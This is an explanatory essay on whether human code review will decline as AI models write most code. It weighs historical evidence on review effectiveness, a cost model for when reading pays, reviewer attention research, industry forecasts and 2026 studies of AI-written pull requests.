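# Will people stop reviewing code as AI writes more of it, and what could replace that review?

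## What human code review is and what it catches

In code review, someone other than the author examines a change to a computer program, usually before the change becomes part of the program. Programmers have done this in some organised form since the 1970s, and in many companies it is the only time a second person sees new code before customers run it. Language models now write most of the code at several large companies, and some engineers expect people to stop reading it. Thorsten Ball, who builds coding agents (language models that edit files, run programs and submit changes with little step-by-step direction), put "code review will die" at the top of a list of sixteen predictions in September 2026. Addy Osmani, who also helps build a coding tool, expects in *The Code Nobody Reads* (2026) that line-by-line reading will disappear for a lot of code, but that someone will still decide what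 ships and answer for it. The computer scientist Martin Monperrus calls human review redundant in *The End of Code Review* and would keep it only for high-risk changes, novel designs and regulated code.

Each of these positions depends on an assumption about what code review achieves today. There is less evidence on that than the reputation of code review suggests, and the evidence is unfavorable to human reviewers.

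### One change, from writing to merging

Take an online shop that promises free shipping on orders of 50 euros or more. A customer complains that an order of exactly 50 euros still paid for postage. A programmer finds the line responsible in her own copy of the code and edits it:

```
- if order_total > 50:
+ if order_total >= 50:
      shipping = 0
```

This display is a diff. The edit removes the line marked with a minus sign and replaces it with the line marked with a plus sign. The unmarked line is context. The programmer also writes a test, a few lines of code that place an order of exactly 50 euros and check that shipping is free. She submits both edits together as a pull request, a proposed set of edits with a short note on what it alters and why. Programmers often call a pull request a "change".

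Automated checkers, which are programs that apply fixed rules, run first. A test suite runs the new test along with all the old ones, and a type checker looks for places where the code uses one kind of data where it needs another. Everything passes. A colleague then gets a notification, opens the diff and comments on particular lines. He asks whether the invoices use the same threshold. The invoices do use it, in a file that the diff does not show, so the author corrects that file too and the colleague approves the change. The author then merges the change, which adds the edits to the shared program. If something goes wrong later, the team can revert the change, which restores the old lines.

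The colleague's question was the useful part of this review. Nothing on his screen prompted it; he asked because he happened to know how the invoices worked. Approving a change is also separate from reading it, and the system records his approval but not how much he read.

### From inspection meetings to a colleague's approval

Code review began as a much more laborious process. Michael Fagan of IBM published the formal version in 1976 in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, which prescribed a team of about four: a trained moderator, preferably from an unrelated project, and the program's designer, coder and tester. The members first studied the documents alone. Then they met for no more than two hours at a time, and one of them paraphrased the work aloud until the team had covered every piece of logic at least once. They listed the errors they found. Afterwards,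 the author fixed everything on the list and the moderator checked the fixes. If the repairs touched more than 5% of the material, the whole team inspected it again. For systems programming, Fagan budgeted 90 to 100 person-hours for the whole inspection, with the meeting covering about 150 lines of code an hour.

The high cost of fixing errors late justified the expense of insphections. Fagan estimated that fixing an error early cost between a hundredth and a tenth as much as fixing it in the last half of the process. A later guide, *Improving Quality Through Software Inspections*, cites a large German company where correcting a defect found in testing cost 14.5 times as much as correcting one found in a formal inspection, and correcting one found by a customer cost 68 times as much. These are companies' own figures, and they predate web services whose owners can replace faulty code within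 minutes.

Inspection was hard to scale. A typical release of AT&T's 5ESS telephone switch in the 1990s, with about half a million lines added or changed, could require about 1,500 inspections, each with four or more people. Finding an hour when everyone was free delayed the work. Fagan (2002), in *A History of Software Inspections*, still credited the method with better quality, faster delivery and lower costs, but most teams chose a different approach. Volunteers on the Apache web server project did frequent, brief reviews of small changes by email, and companies built tools that let reviewers comment whenever they had time. According to Monperrus, very different kinds of projects converged on the same practice, in which one or two people review a small change, each at their own desk.

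### What reviewers find

The best-known study of this lighter practice is *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, published in 2013, in which Bacchelli and Bird examined whether review at Microsoft delivers what people want from it. They watched 17 developers and testers from 16 product teams review real changes, interviewing them as they worked. They drew 200 discussion threads at random from the company's review tool and sorted all 570 comments in them by subject. They also ran surveys, which 165 managers and 873 programmers answered.

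Finding defects was the most common main reason programmers gave for review, chosen by 44%. But only 78 of the 570 review comments (14%) concerned defects. Another 165 (29%) suggested improvements that didn't affect correctness, such as clearer names or the removal of unused code, and the next largest group consisted of questions and answers about the purpose of the change. Of the comments on defects, 65 dealt with logic, mostly simple mistakes such as a forgotten corner case, and five dealt with security. One senior developer reported often seeing reviewers comment on formatting while missing security problems in the same change.

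The reason, as far as Bacchelli and Bird could establish, was how well reviewers understood the code. Survey respondents rated finding defects as the review task that requires the most understanding of a change, and 91% said that unfamiliar files take longer to review. A reviewer who doesn't know the surrounding code can still criticise a variable name, but can't tell that the invoices use the same threshold.

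The 14% is a share of comments, though people often cite it as if it measured how many bugs review catches. A single comment about a fault that would have lost customers' data may be worth more than fifty about naming. The sample also left out threads with fewer than two comments, so a bug report would not appear if the author fixed the bug without replying.

Fagan defined an inspection's detection rate as the errors it finds divided by all the errors in the product before the inspection. In a business program of 4,439 statements at the insurer Aetna, inspections of the design and the code together found 82% of the errors. Unit testing found the remaining 18%, and no more appeared in six months of use. In a systems programming project at IBM, the two inspections together found about two thirds of the errors discovered during development, so the code inspection alone found fewer than that.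 Both rates are optimistic because the totals leave out errors that nobody discovered. Fagan was also the method's inventor, and he warned that the IBM results might not hold elsewhere.

Fagan's results suggest that less formal review catches fewer errors. Later testing found 38% fewer errors per thousand lines in an inspected sample than in one that had gone through a walk-through, a looser group reading led by the code's author. Firm rates are scarce for modern review because in everyday work nobody knows how many faults a change contained to begin with. Monperrus, who argues that agents can already review code better than people, lists a controlled comparison of the two on changes with known faults as research still to do.

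The available evidence is indirect. Monperrus cites *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*, a 2015 paper in which Microsoft researchers concluded that the main value of review is shared knowledge and easier maintenance. Another study in the same literature survey found that software with more of its changes reviewed had fewer defects after release, but Monperrus points out that disciplined teams may simply be better at both reviewing changes and avoiding defects. It seems safe to assume that one colleague reading alone between other tasks catches a smaller share of defects than four trained people working through 150 lines an hour, but how much smaller is uncertain.

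Code review can miss serious faults, as it did with the Heartbleed bug in OpenSSL, a free library that encrypts a large part of the world's web traffic. In late 2011 a contributor submitted support for a "heartbeat", a message that one computer sends to check that another is still connected. The sender transmits a few bytes and states how many there are, and the receiver sends the same bytes back. The new code did not check the stated number against the number of bytes received. An attacker could send one byte, claim to have sent about 64,000, and receive whatever lay next to that byte in the server's memory, which might include passwords or the server's secret keys. An experienced OpenSSL developer reviewed the change and accepted it. The library shipped with the fault in March 2012, and the public learned of it in April 2014, after researchers at Google and at the Finnish company Codenomicon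 had found it independently.

Heartbleed was an escaped defect, a fault that passes every check before merging. It was hard to see in a diff because the mistake was a missing line, one that should have compared the stated length with the actual length. Decades earlier, Fagan had noticed that most of the logic errors in the Aetna program were also omissions.

Any replacement should be judged against this record. A substitute that misses a third of the known faults does about as well as the inspections in Fagan's IBM project, where several people met to inspect the work. One that catches mainly simple logic errors does roughly what the reviewers in Bacchelli and Bird's Microsoft study did.

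### What else review is for

Review also spreads knowledge. All but one of the people Bacchelli and Bird interviewed gave learning as a reason for it. One developer added the whole team's mailing list as an optional reviewer so that everybody would hear about the change before it went in. A manager valued review for training "backup developers" in areas that only one or two experts understood. Little of this shows up in the comments, and only 12 in the sample were plainly about teaching, so a count of faults will miss it. A team that stops reviewing code loses this benefit even if its software gets no worse.

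A third job of review is protection against insiders. Managers at Microsoft told Bacchelli and Bird that nobody should be able to "secretly" make changes that might break the code or alter what it does. With review, an employee with a grudge, or an outsider with a stolen password, has to get a harmful edit past someone else. This safeguard depends on the reviewer's independence as much as on their skill. Coding agents complicate it because a programmer can direct an agent and then approve the result alone, so only one person has seen the change instead of the two who would have seen it if a colleague had reviewed the programmer's work.

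Review also makes a named person accountable for accepting a change, and people tend to check more carefully when their name is on the approval. Osmani wants every change to have a person who "owns the decision" to ship it, no matter how much of the checking machines do. Even Monperrus keeps a named human for code where the law requires one, and considers it unsettled who is accountable when an agent approves something harmful.

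### Degrees of decline

Predictions that review will end often run together several quite different situations.

| Degree | What a person does before the merge | What remains of human review |
|---|---|---|
| Every line read | Reads the whole diff and approves it | All four jobs, as well as people manage them |
| Risky parts read | Chooses the sensitive code, such as payments or login, reads that and approves the whole | Fault-finding, shared knowledge and protection against insiders for the chosen parts; a named approver for everything |
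| Approved without reading | Approves on the strength of passing tests, a summary or an AI reviewer's report | A named approver and little else |
| Merged with no person involved | Nothing | None of the four jobs |

Osmani says that in his own work a person approves what merges and decides each time how closely to read it, concentrating on the risky parts. Monperrus thinks that human review of agents' code already amounts to approving it without reading it, because the code looks plausible, the tests pass and careful review takes too long. He proposes letting agents approve most changes with no person involved.

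The first three degrees are hard to tell apart from the outside because each leaves the same approval in the records. A company can therefore report that a person approved every change while its staff read very little. Not every reviewer read every line in the past, either. Microsoft's developers were complaining about superficial reviews in 2012, when people wrote all the code.

### How much code models write now

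The AI-generated share of Google's new code rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% by autumn 2025 and has since reached 75%, according to The Decoder's *75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Google says its developers review this code.

Anthropic is further along, with its model Claude writing over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to its filing for a stock-market listing, which LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) covered. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) puts the share at roughly 90% for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Some companies count new code and others count changes, so small differences between their figures mean little.

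The most informative breakdown comes from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which in October 2026 reported separately how much code AI writes and how much people direct that work. Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026) reports that AI produced 91.3% of the laboratory's code changes as of September, but only 11.9% of pull requests were fully autonomous, which DeepMind defines as needing fewer than three rounds of human instruction. In the other 88.1%, people set the direction, corrected the model over several rounds or rewrote central parts by hand.

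These figures describe how the code was written. They don't show how carefully anyone reviewed a pull request before it was merged, whether it took two instructions to produce or ten rounds of correction.

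## Why better AI code could lead people to read less of it

The usual argument for reading less code is economic. Companies pay programmers to read changes mainly in the hope of catching serious faults before customers run into them. If models write code with fewer faults, an hour of reading prevents fewer failures, and at some point the hour costs more than it saves.

### When reading pays for itself

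Four quantities matter here:

- *p* is the chance that a change contains a serious defect.
- *d* is the share of serious defects that a reader catches.
- *L* is the cost of the failure if the defect reaches users.
- *c* is the cost of reading the change.

On average, reading a change prevents a loss of p × d × L. It pays when

p × d × L > c

and stops paying once p drops below c / (d × L).

Here is an example with invented figures. At an online shop, reading a change takes an hour and costs $100. The reader catches 30% of serious defects, and each one missed costs $5,000 in refunds and repairs. If one change in ten has a serious defect, reading prevents an average loss of $150 per change, which is more than it costs. If one change in twenty does, reading prevents only $75. Reading breaks even when 6.7% of changes have a serious defect. For code that moves money between bank accounts, where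 a missed defect costs $1 million, the same reading is worth its cost until fewer than one change in 3,000 (0.033%) has a serious defect.

If a model cut p from 10% to 1%, reading code would no longer be worth its cost at the shop. At the bank, reading would still prevent an average loss of $3,000 per change, thirty times its cost. So if people do stop reading, they should stop at different times in different places. Even a single company may stop reading changes to page layouts while it still reads changes to payments.

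The cost of a failure depends on more than the type of business. Ewerlöf (2026) argues in *Coding is NOT solved* that the time engineers spend understanding code should depend on how much risk they can tolerate, which depends on how many people use the software, whether a fault in one part brings down others, and how soon somebody notices. A company can therefore lower L without improving its code.

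Some programmers think L is already falling. In *Human PR Review Is Next*, Martin (2026) says he stopped reading his agents' code, while admitting that this isn't safe. He argues that bugs matter less than they used to because the system that wrote them can also fix them. If quick repairs cut the shop's loss from $5,000 to $1,000, reading a change would no longer be worth an hour of someone's time once p fell to 33%, or one seriously defective change in three. This argument only applies to failures that a repair can undo, and fixing a program doesn't recover passwords it has already leaked.

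Machines can also review code more cheaply. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) puts the average cost of a review by the company's AI reviewer at $15 to $25. At $20, and supposing it caught the same 30% of defects, such a review would pay for itself at the shop until p fell to 1.3%. As agents catch more defects, fewer are left for a person to find, while the person's time costs as much as ever. Monperrus's economic claim rests on this effect, and he believes that human review of most routine changes already costs more than it is worth. He reports that developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15% of their working hours on review, but he has no figure for how many serious defects people still catch after an agent has reviewed the code. Without that figure, nobody can tell whether human review of routine changes is still worth its cost.

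The rule also counts only defects, and review has other uses. Replying to Monperrus in *There is more to code review than (automatable) detection*, John Allspaw (2026) argues that when an experienced engineer reads a change and says she doesn't understand it, her confusion is itself a finding, because it means that the code is too complex or its purpose unclear. A company could add the value of such benefits to the left-hand side. If shared knowledge and clearer code were worth $40 per change to the shop, reading would still be worth the cost until p fell to 4%.

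A harder problem is that L is an average, and a few disasters may account for most of it. The Heartbleed change looked like a minor addition to OpenSSL, and a reviewer in 2011 would probably have greatly underestimated the damage a failure could do.

### Fewer faults per change, more faults in total

Better code doesn't guarantee fewer failures, because when code is easier to produce, people produce more of it. Suppose the shop's programmers used to merge 1,000 changes a year and now merge 5,000 with a better model, while the other figures stay the same.

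| | 1,000 changes, all read | 5,000 better changes, all read | 5,000 better changes, none read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious defect | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| Serious defects written | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Defects that readers catch | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Defects that reach users | 70 | 70 | 100 |
| Cost of reading | $100,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Cost of failures | $350,000 | $350,000 | $500,000 |

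Reading all 5,000 changes would cost $500,000 and prevent $150,000 of losses, so the shop stops reading. Its customers then encounter 100 serious faults a year, up from 70, even though each change is much safer. The shop may be right to accept this, since it gets five times as many improvements for only slightly more money. But if the $5,000 covers the shop's losses and not its customers', the shop will stop reading sooner than its customers would want.

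The team that builds Claude Code reports in *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang et al., 2026) that it was merging over twice as many changes in September as in June, and that the share it later reverted had dropped by over 40%. If merges had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the number of reverts would have risen by 20%. Both figures are minimums, so the actual number of reverts could have risen or fallen. Reverts are also a rough measure of failure, because engineers often fix a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one.

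This team applies something close to the decision rule. Software sorts each change by risk and requires approval from two people, one person or nobody, though some parts of the code always need a person. The team wants most changes to merge with at most one person involved, who may be the author, without any increase in reverts or incidents. Wang and co-authors explain that saving time on review doesn't help if people spend that time repairing what bad code breaks. A team can judge its results differently depending on whether it tracks the number of failures or the rate. In the invented example, the failure rate falls from 7% of changes to 2%, which looks like a clear success, but the number of failures rises.

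### More changes than people can read

At some companies, the number of changes alone may end line-by-line reading, whatever the quality of the code. Anthropic (2026) reports that it merged about 2,500 changes a day into its main code repository in May 2026, and over 30,000 a day as of September. The second figure looks like a peak in the company's own chart, which Willison (2026) describes month by month in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*. Merges started the year at around 1,000 each weekday, passed 10,000 by mid-August and stood at about 17,000 in early September. They reached 30,401 on one day, 9 September.

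*The code review is dead... long live the code review*, from the consultancy Thoughtworks, gives the example of an agent writing 500 lines in five seconds that an engineer would need thirty minutes to review thoroughly. At half an hour per change, 2,500 changes would occupy about 156 people for an eight-hour day. The early September level would occupy more than 1,000 people and the peak nearly 1,900. Even half an hour is quick, at over six times the pace Fagan set for inspection meetings. Wang and co-authors, whose own code is kept outside the main repository, call manual line-by-line review at such speeds "incredibly difficult if not impossible".

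Few companies are in this position yet. Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring other software, set out to double its engineers' output in a year. Its *30 to 70 PRs a Day* reports that merges on the busiest weekdays rose from about 30 to about 70. Reviewing 70 changes at half an hour each would take four or five people a full working day, which is a lot of work, but a company could decide to do it.

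Volume affects two of the four quantities. It raises c, because an hour spent on one change keeps the others waiting, and authors often wait more than a day for a first response even without the extra load. It also lowers d, because people with a long queue read faster. Thoughtworks expects overloaded reviewers to approve without looking or to quibble about style. In March 2026, when output per engineer had grown 200% in a year, Anthropic said its customers reported that many changes were skimmed rather than read carefully. Both companies sell help with the problem they describe, though Osmani makes the same point about his own workplace. The typical Anthropic engineer merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and Osmani doubts that anybody reads eight times as much carefully.

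### Attention when faults are rare

Better code may also make the remaining review less effective, because people tend to miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Psychologists have studied this for decades in people who search X-rays and luggage scans. When Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, the proportion of targets that volunteers missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained searchers may miss 40% or more of targets even when one image in ten has one.

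Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital screening service's normal work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half the images showed cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of these cancers in everyday work than in that session.

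Part of the explanation may be boredom. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, gave 60 people more than 1,400 searches each for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of the searches for some participants and in 50% for others. After one in four searches, participants reported whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for the larger part of the rise in missed targets when the T was rare.

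Telling people to be careful probably won't help much. Experimenters have tried forcing searchers to wait before answering, and tracking their eyes to show them which areas they had skipped, but neither removed the effect (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*). In that paper's own experiment, with 102 students, adding images with known targets and telling people afterwards where the target had been helped. The benefit was greatest for targets that resembled the planted ones. A software company could plant known bugs in its review queue in the same way, but this evidence suggests its reviewers would mostly get better at spotting bugs of the planted kinds. High stakes may not keep people alert either. In the experiments in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, when rewards and frequency favoured different targets, frequency influenced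 what people found more than rewards did.

Psychologists who study people supervising machines call it automation complacency when an operator checks an automated system less often than they should and misses its failures as a result. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* summarises evidence that both experts and novices do this, and more so with highly reliable systems. In one experiment, people caught more of the machine's errors when it was less reliable, but at every level of reliability they caught fewer than people who did the whole task by hand. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* reports that operators of systems that fail about once in 10 million hours of use tend to underestimate the chance of any error. Some of this reduced checking may be sensible. Engineers' models of monitoring, which *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact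 of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes, assume that people look at something when the expected value of looking justifies the effort. A reviewer who skims the work of a model that is usually right may be applying the same rule.

These findings apply only partly to code. A diff resembles a mammogram in that it stays in view until the expert moves on. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* distinguishes studying such an image from watching for signals that appear briefly. But a T always looks the same, while a serious defect can take any form, and finding it usually means working out what the program will do. Reviewers also look for lesser problems, such as unclear names and missing tests, which may keep them alert or may use up their attention. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers who had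 an AI-written review found more minor problems, but no more of the serious ones.

The effect probably runs in the same direction for code, but its size is a guess. If it were as large as in Wolfe's experiment, where the share of targets people found dropped from 93% to 70%, a reader who used to catch 30% of serious defects would catch about 23%. The shop's break-even point would rise from 6.7% to about 8.9%. That shift is modest compared with the effect of a model that cuts the number of defects to a fifth, so inattention would speed up a decline in reading more than it would cause one.

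### The comparison with compilers

The first programmers wrote the instructions that a processor carries out. Today programs called compilers translate programmers' code into those instructions, and almost nobody reads the result. The argument is that if programmers could stop reading processor instructions, they can also stop reading the code that compilers translate.

Compilers earned that trust in ways anyone can check. A programming language has a definition, often a published standard, of what each expression means, so programmers can check a compiler's output against it. The same version of a compiler with the same settings normally turns the same code into the same instructions, so past tests remain good evidence. Because huge numbers of programmers rely on a few compilers, someone soon runs into most bugs, and one repair fixes the problem for everyone. Compilers still have bugs, but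 when a program goes wrong, the programmer is nearly always right to suspect her own code first.

A language model gives no such fixed translation. Osmani argues that nobody can certify it as people certified older code generators, because it doesn't reliably give the same answer twice. An operator can remove much of that variation by keeping the same version of the model and switching off its random choices, so the larger problem may be that plain English doesn't settle exactly what the code should be. A compiler that receives `order_total > 50` has one meaning to preserve, but a model asked for "free shipping over 50 euros" may write `>` or `>=`. Both are reasonable readings, but only `>` charges postage on an order of exactly 50 euros.

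Programmers who ignore a compiler's output still have their source code, an exact statement of what the program does. If nobody reads the code a model writes, that exact statement goes unread, and the English request is too vague to replace it.

In *What I believe about the future of software development*, Thorsten Ball (2026) answers the objection about determinism by arguing that, after 80 years of predictable computers, people confuse how computers have worked with how they must work. He has a point, since human programmers don't write the same code twice either, and companies depend on their work every day. But those companies test and review programmers' code because it varies in this way. His argument therefore supports trusting a model as one trusts a capable colleague, whose work still gets checked. Monperrus goes further and describes agents' reviews as deterministic, which is true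 of most automated checkers but not, in general, of a language model.

The decision rule requires only that p be low, not that the translation be fixed, and a company could establish a low p by counting defects over many thousands of changes. But that record may not stay valid for long. A compiler's good reputation can build up over decades of use, while a record of a model's defects covers only that model and the kinds of task it did. The next release may be better on average and still fail in new places. Willison's version of the Anthropic chart marks nine dates between February and the start of September 2026 on which Anthropic released new models.

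### Who expects what, and by when

In February 2025, before most people were predicting that programmers would stop reading code, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, coined the term "vibe coding" for a way of working in which he always pressed "Accept All" and no longer read the diffs. He had throwaway weekend projects in mind, where a failure does almost no harm, so by the decision rule he was right not to read them.

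The boldest dated forecast for professional work comes from David Loker of CodeRabbit, which sells an AI reviewer. In *Nobody is going to read the code*, Loker (2026) predicted on 12 May 2026 that within twelve months most developers would not be looking at code at all. He predicted this even though he thinks AI tools are still much worse than people at writing correct code. In terms of the rule, a high p alone is a reason to read more. But he argues that agents produce too much code, which makes c too high, and that reviewers are bad at catching agents' typical mistakes, such as gaps in error handling, which makes d too low.

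Ball reaches a similar conclusion from the opposite premise. He thinks code review is already dead, and that people will soon be unable to find a fault in a model's code in any reasonable time, so reading it will achieve nothing. He expects most remaining bugs to come from asking for the wrong thing. His evidence is mainly experience, including 900 lines of code for a small circuit board that compiled without errors and ran perfectly the first time. He gives no date, and expects new software to take a generation to replace the old.

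Loker and Ball can't both be right about the quality of AI-written code. If Ball is right, users lose little by no longer reading it. If Loker is right, they will miss many defects that a reader could have caught, unless other checks catch them.

Kirill Skrygan, who runs the programming-tool company JetBrains, expects human review to last a little longer. *The end of manual code review?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported on 23 November that he thinks it will be hard to find an engineering organisation where people still review code manually in two years. AI agents built on different models would check each other's work, and people would set the agents' rules. Skrygan, Loker, Ball and Osmani all work on products that would benefit from the change they predict, and Osmani says so openly. Monperrus, a professor at KTH in Stockholm, has no such product to sell, but his paper contains an argument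 and a survey of other people's results, not new measurements.

Osmani doesn't give a date. He argues that how fast a team or an industry stops reading code depends on how hard it is to check code that nobody has read, and how hard it is to undo a failure that the checks miss. The second factor is close to L. The simple rule leaves out the first, which is the effort required by whatever replaces reading. That effort could fall steeply if AI makes formal proofs easy to produce, as the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann expects. Osmani's forecast seems the most useful of them, because it explains why the same model could lead a company that can withdraw a faulty web page in minutes to stop reading code, but change very little at a maker of medical devices.

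Ewerlöf would accept some of this. He lists four kinds of software that don't strictly need anyone to read the code: personal tools, demonstrations of an idea, throwaway automation whose results are easy to check, and cyberweapons, whose risk is deliberately directed at a target. But he argues that most software that companies hire engineers to write is in fields such as healthcare, finance and aviation, where a mistake can lead to financial loss or death. He also objects that, even if p is low, nobody can take responsibility for what they don't understand, and somebody has to understand the system when it fails. Ewerlöf and Osmani agree that the effort spent checking code should depend on how much harm a failure could do, but they disagree about how much commercial software is low-stakes enough to leave unread.

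GitHub, which popularized the pull request, takes a firmer position. Its *Code review in the age of AI* (2025) insists that developers will always make the final decision to merge. It also says that people will still make design choices, train junior colleagues and decide whether to build something at all. In GitHub's interviews with developers, reviewers questioned AI-written changes as hard as anyone else's. This is some evidence against complacency, though the interviews took place before the steepest growth in volume.

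GitHub's prediction and Ball's are more compatible than they look, because a person can own the decision to merge code without having read it. But GitHub also expects developers to understand whatever they submit. The Claude Code team already merges its lowest-risk changes without requiring a person's approval, but its motto for engineers is "You land it, you own it".

For now, many companies' rules are much closer to GitHub's position than to Skrygan's. In a survey of 500 engineering leaders that Stokel-Walker cites, 57% said they still require a person to review every line of AI-generated code, though approval records can't show how often anyone reads every line.

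## What has been measured about AI-written code and its review

If the economic argument is right, each AI-written change should by now cause fewer failures than before, and people should put less effort into reviewing it. Research from 2026 only weakly supports the first prediction. Researchers found no sudden drop in quality where AI took over much of the writing, but their measures miss slow and hidden faults. Review effort has clearly fallen at one company whose records researchers analysed in detail. For public projects, studies have reached different conclusions about whether human review is fading or recovering, partly because researchers define review differently.

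### Failures after merging

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company with several hundred engineers that sells customer-support software to other businesses. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests each of them merged within a year. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Over that period, the share that the company labelled as AI-written rose from almost zero to about 90%. If models wrote much worse code than people, the company should have had to undo far more code as that share rose.

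Reverts made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests as AI wrote more of the code. The researchers also found that in the week or two after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository (the store that holds a program's code) than to open a new feature there.

He and colleagues estimate that, at the levels of AI use reached by April 2026, a developer produced about 1.8 times as many pull requests as before and about 1.4 times as many reverts. The number of reverts therefore rose even though reverts per pull request fell by about a fifth. Bug fixes increased 2.6-fold, more than new features or maintenance work. Developers may have been repairing old faults they hadn't had time to fix, or new faults that the models had introduced. The researchers couldn't tell which because they had no access to the company's list of reported problems.

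*From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) compared open-source projects before and after they adopted AI and found no robust rise in defect-related work or broad decline in code quality. The share of edits that touched tests rose by 6.7%, an increase small enough to be due to chance.

These measures capture only faults that somebody noticed quickly. Heartbleed took two years to come to light, so a study of this kind would have counted it as a successful merge. Other problems build up slowly. He and colleagues cite an earlier study, partly by the same researchers, in which the coding tool Cursor sped up open-source projects in the short term but made their code more complex in the long term. They also cite evidence that people and agents rewrite agents' code more often than other code. But they mention a controlled experiment in which developers who later extended AI-assisted code were at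 no disadvantage.

A better test of the argument would compare defects in code written by successive models on similar work. This is difficult with company records because everybody gets a new model in the same month, so its effect is hard to separate from that of other changes made that month. He and colleagues attempted a similar comparison, but of output. After three releases of Anthropic's models between September 2025 and February 2026, developers who used AI showed no clear gain over colleagues who didn't. Only 36 developers were still working without AI after the last release, so the comparison could easily have missed an effect. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied over 100,000 developers across three generations of coding tools and found that coding activity rose by 180% but software releases rose by only 30%. Both studies measured quantity.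 The Claude Code team's falling revert share is closer to a measure of defects, but it comes from the company that makes the model.

### What reviewers reject or send back

Reviewers' decisions before the merge are another indication of quality. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) collected 9,799 agent-written pull requests that had drawn at least one human comment, all from public projects with 500 or more stars, GitHub's version of bookmarks. The maintainers, who run these projects and decide what goes into them, merged 63% of the pull requests.

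Maintainers rejected the other 37%, but not always because the code was bad. The researchers read 353 of the rejections and found a visible technical failure, such as a failing test or a reviewer reporting that the change didn't work, in only 36%. Another 31% were rejected for workflow reasons, such as somebody having already submitted the same fix or the pull request having gone stale. The remaining 33% had no recorded reason. If that sample is typical, maintainers rejected about 13% of the agents' changes for a clear technical failure, or 25% if every unexplained rejection was also for a technical failure.

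Of 364 merged changes that the researchers read, 79% showed no sign that a reviewer had asked for or made any correction. In 15%, a reviewer either gave feedback that the agent acted on or made the correction themselves, mostly to add missing tests or follow the project's conventions. The rest were unclear. The share corrected in either of these ways ranged from 59% for GitHub's Copilot to less than 1% for OpenAI's Codex. This gap doesn't show which model is better, because the agents worked in different projects with different practices. A change merged without correction may have been good, or the reviewer may have barely looked at it.

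*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) surveyed research comparing how often maintainers accept code changes from agents and from people. Maintainers accepted agents' changes less often than people's in some studies, but accepted changes from Claude and Codex more often in others. Many of these studies use the same public collection of pull requests, AIDev, but reach opposite results depending on which agents and projects they include. AIDev dates from 2025, so much of its code comes from models that their makers have since replaced.

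Evidence from inside companies suggests that reviewers have been finding more to object to. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) analyses 300 million work events at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. The firms adopted AI tools at different times. The paper takes the change in each firm's output after adoption and subtracts the change over the same months at firms that had not yet adopted the tools or never did. This removes anything that affected every firm equally, such as a holiday season. The result is a fair estimate of the tools' effect if both groups would have changed in the same way without them.

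Chen and Stratton found that firms produced 30% more lines of code and 23% more pull requests after adopting coding agents. The increase in tasks closed in Jira, a program for tracking work, was too small to distinguish from zero, and the data rule out an increase larger than 12%. Teams normally close a task once its code is in use. The tasks didn't appear to have become bigger either, based on estimates of how long each would take an engineer. The researchers attribute the gap between code produced and tasks finished to review, which took longer and involved more comments, with a larger share of changes needing revision.

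Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-generated article about the paper, reports that the number of requested changes per pull request nearly doubled, while pull requests stayed the same size. Bigger pull requests would attract more objections, so the unchanged size suggests that first drafts got worse. It doesn't prove this, because some firms tightened their approval rules after outages, and stricter reviewers send more back even if the code is as good as before. One junior engineer interviewed for the paper worked on a project where only one senior colleague could approve changes, and that colleague reviewed the junior's work about once a week.

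An earlier draft of the paper, based on 500 firms, looked more favorable. Jellyfish, the analytics company that supplied the data and whose customers are in it, summarised that draft as showing that code quality didn't seem to suffer. The current version makes that summary hard to defend, at least for code as it arrives at review. Chen and Stratton's results are compatible with the flat revert rates elsewhere, because a fault that a reviewer sends back never reaches users. But they fit badly with the idea that models' code was already so good by early 2026 that reading it achieved nothing.

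### Human review at one company

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. The kinds of review that pull requests received changed as follows over the whole period.

| Share of pull requests with | At the start | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
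| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| A review by an AI reviewer | about 19% | about 84% |

Nearly all of the decline in human review was in reviews with written comments. Approvals without comments held steady at about half of all pull requests.

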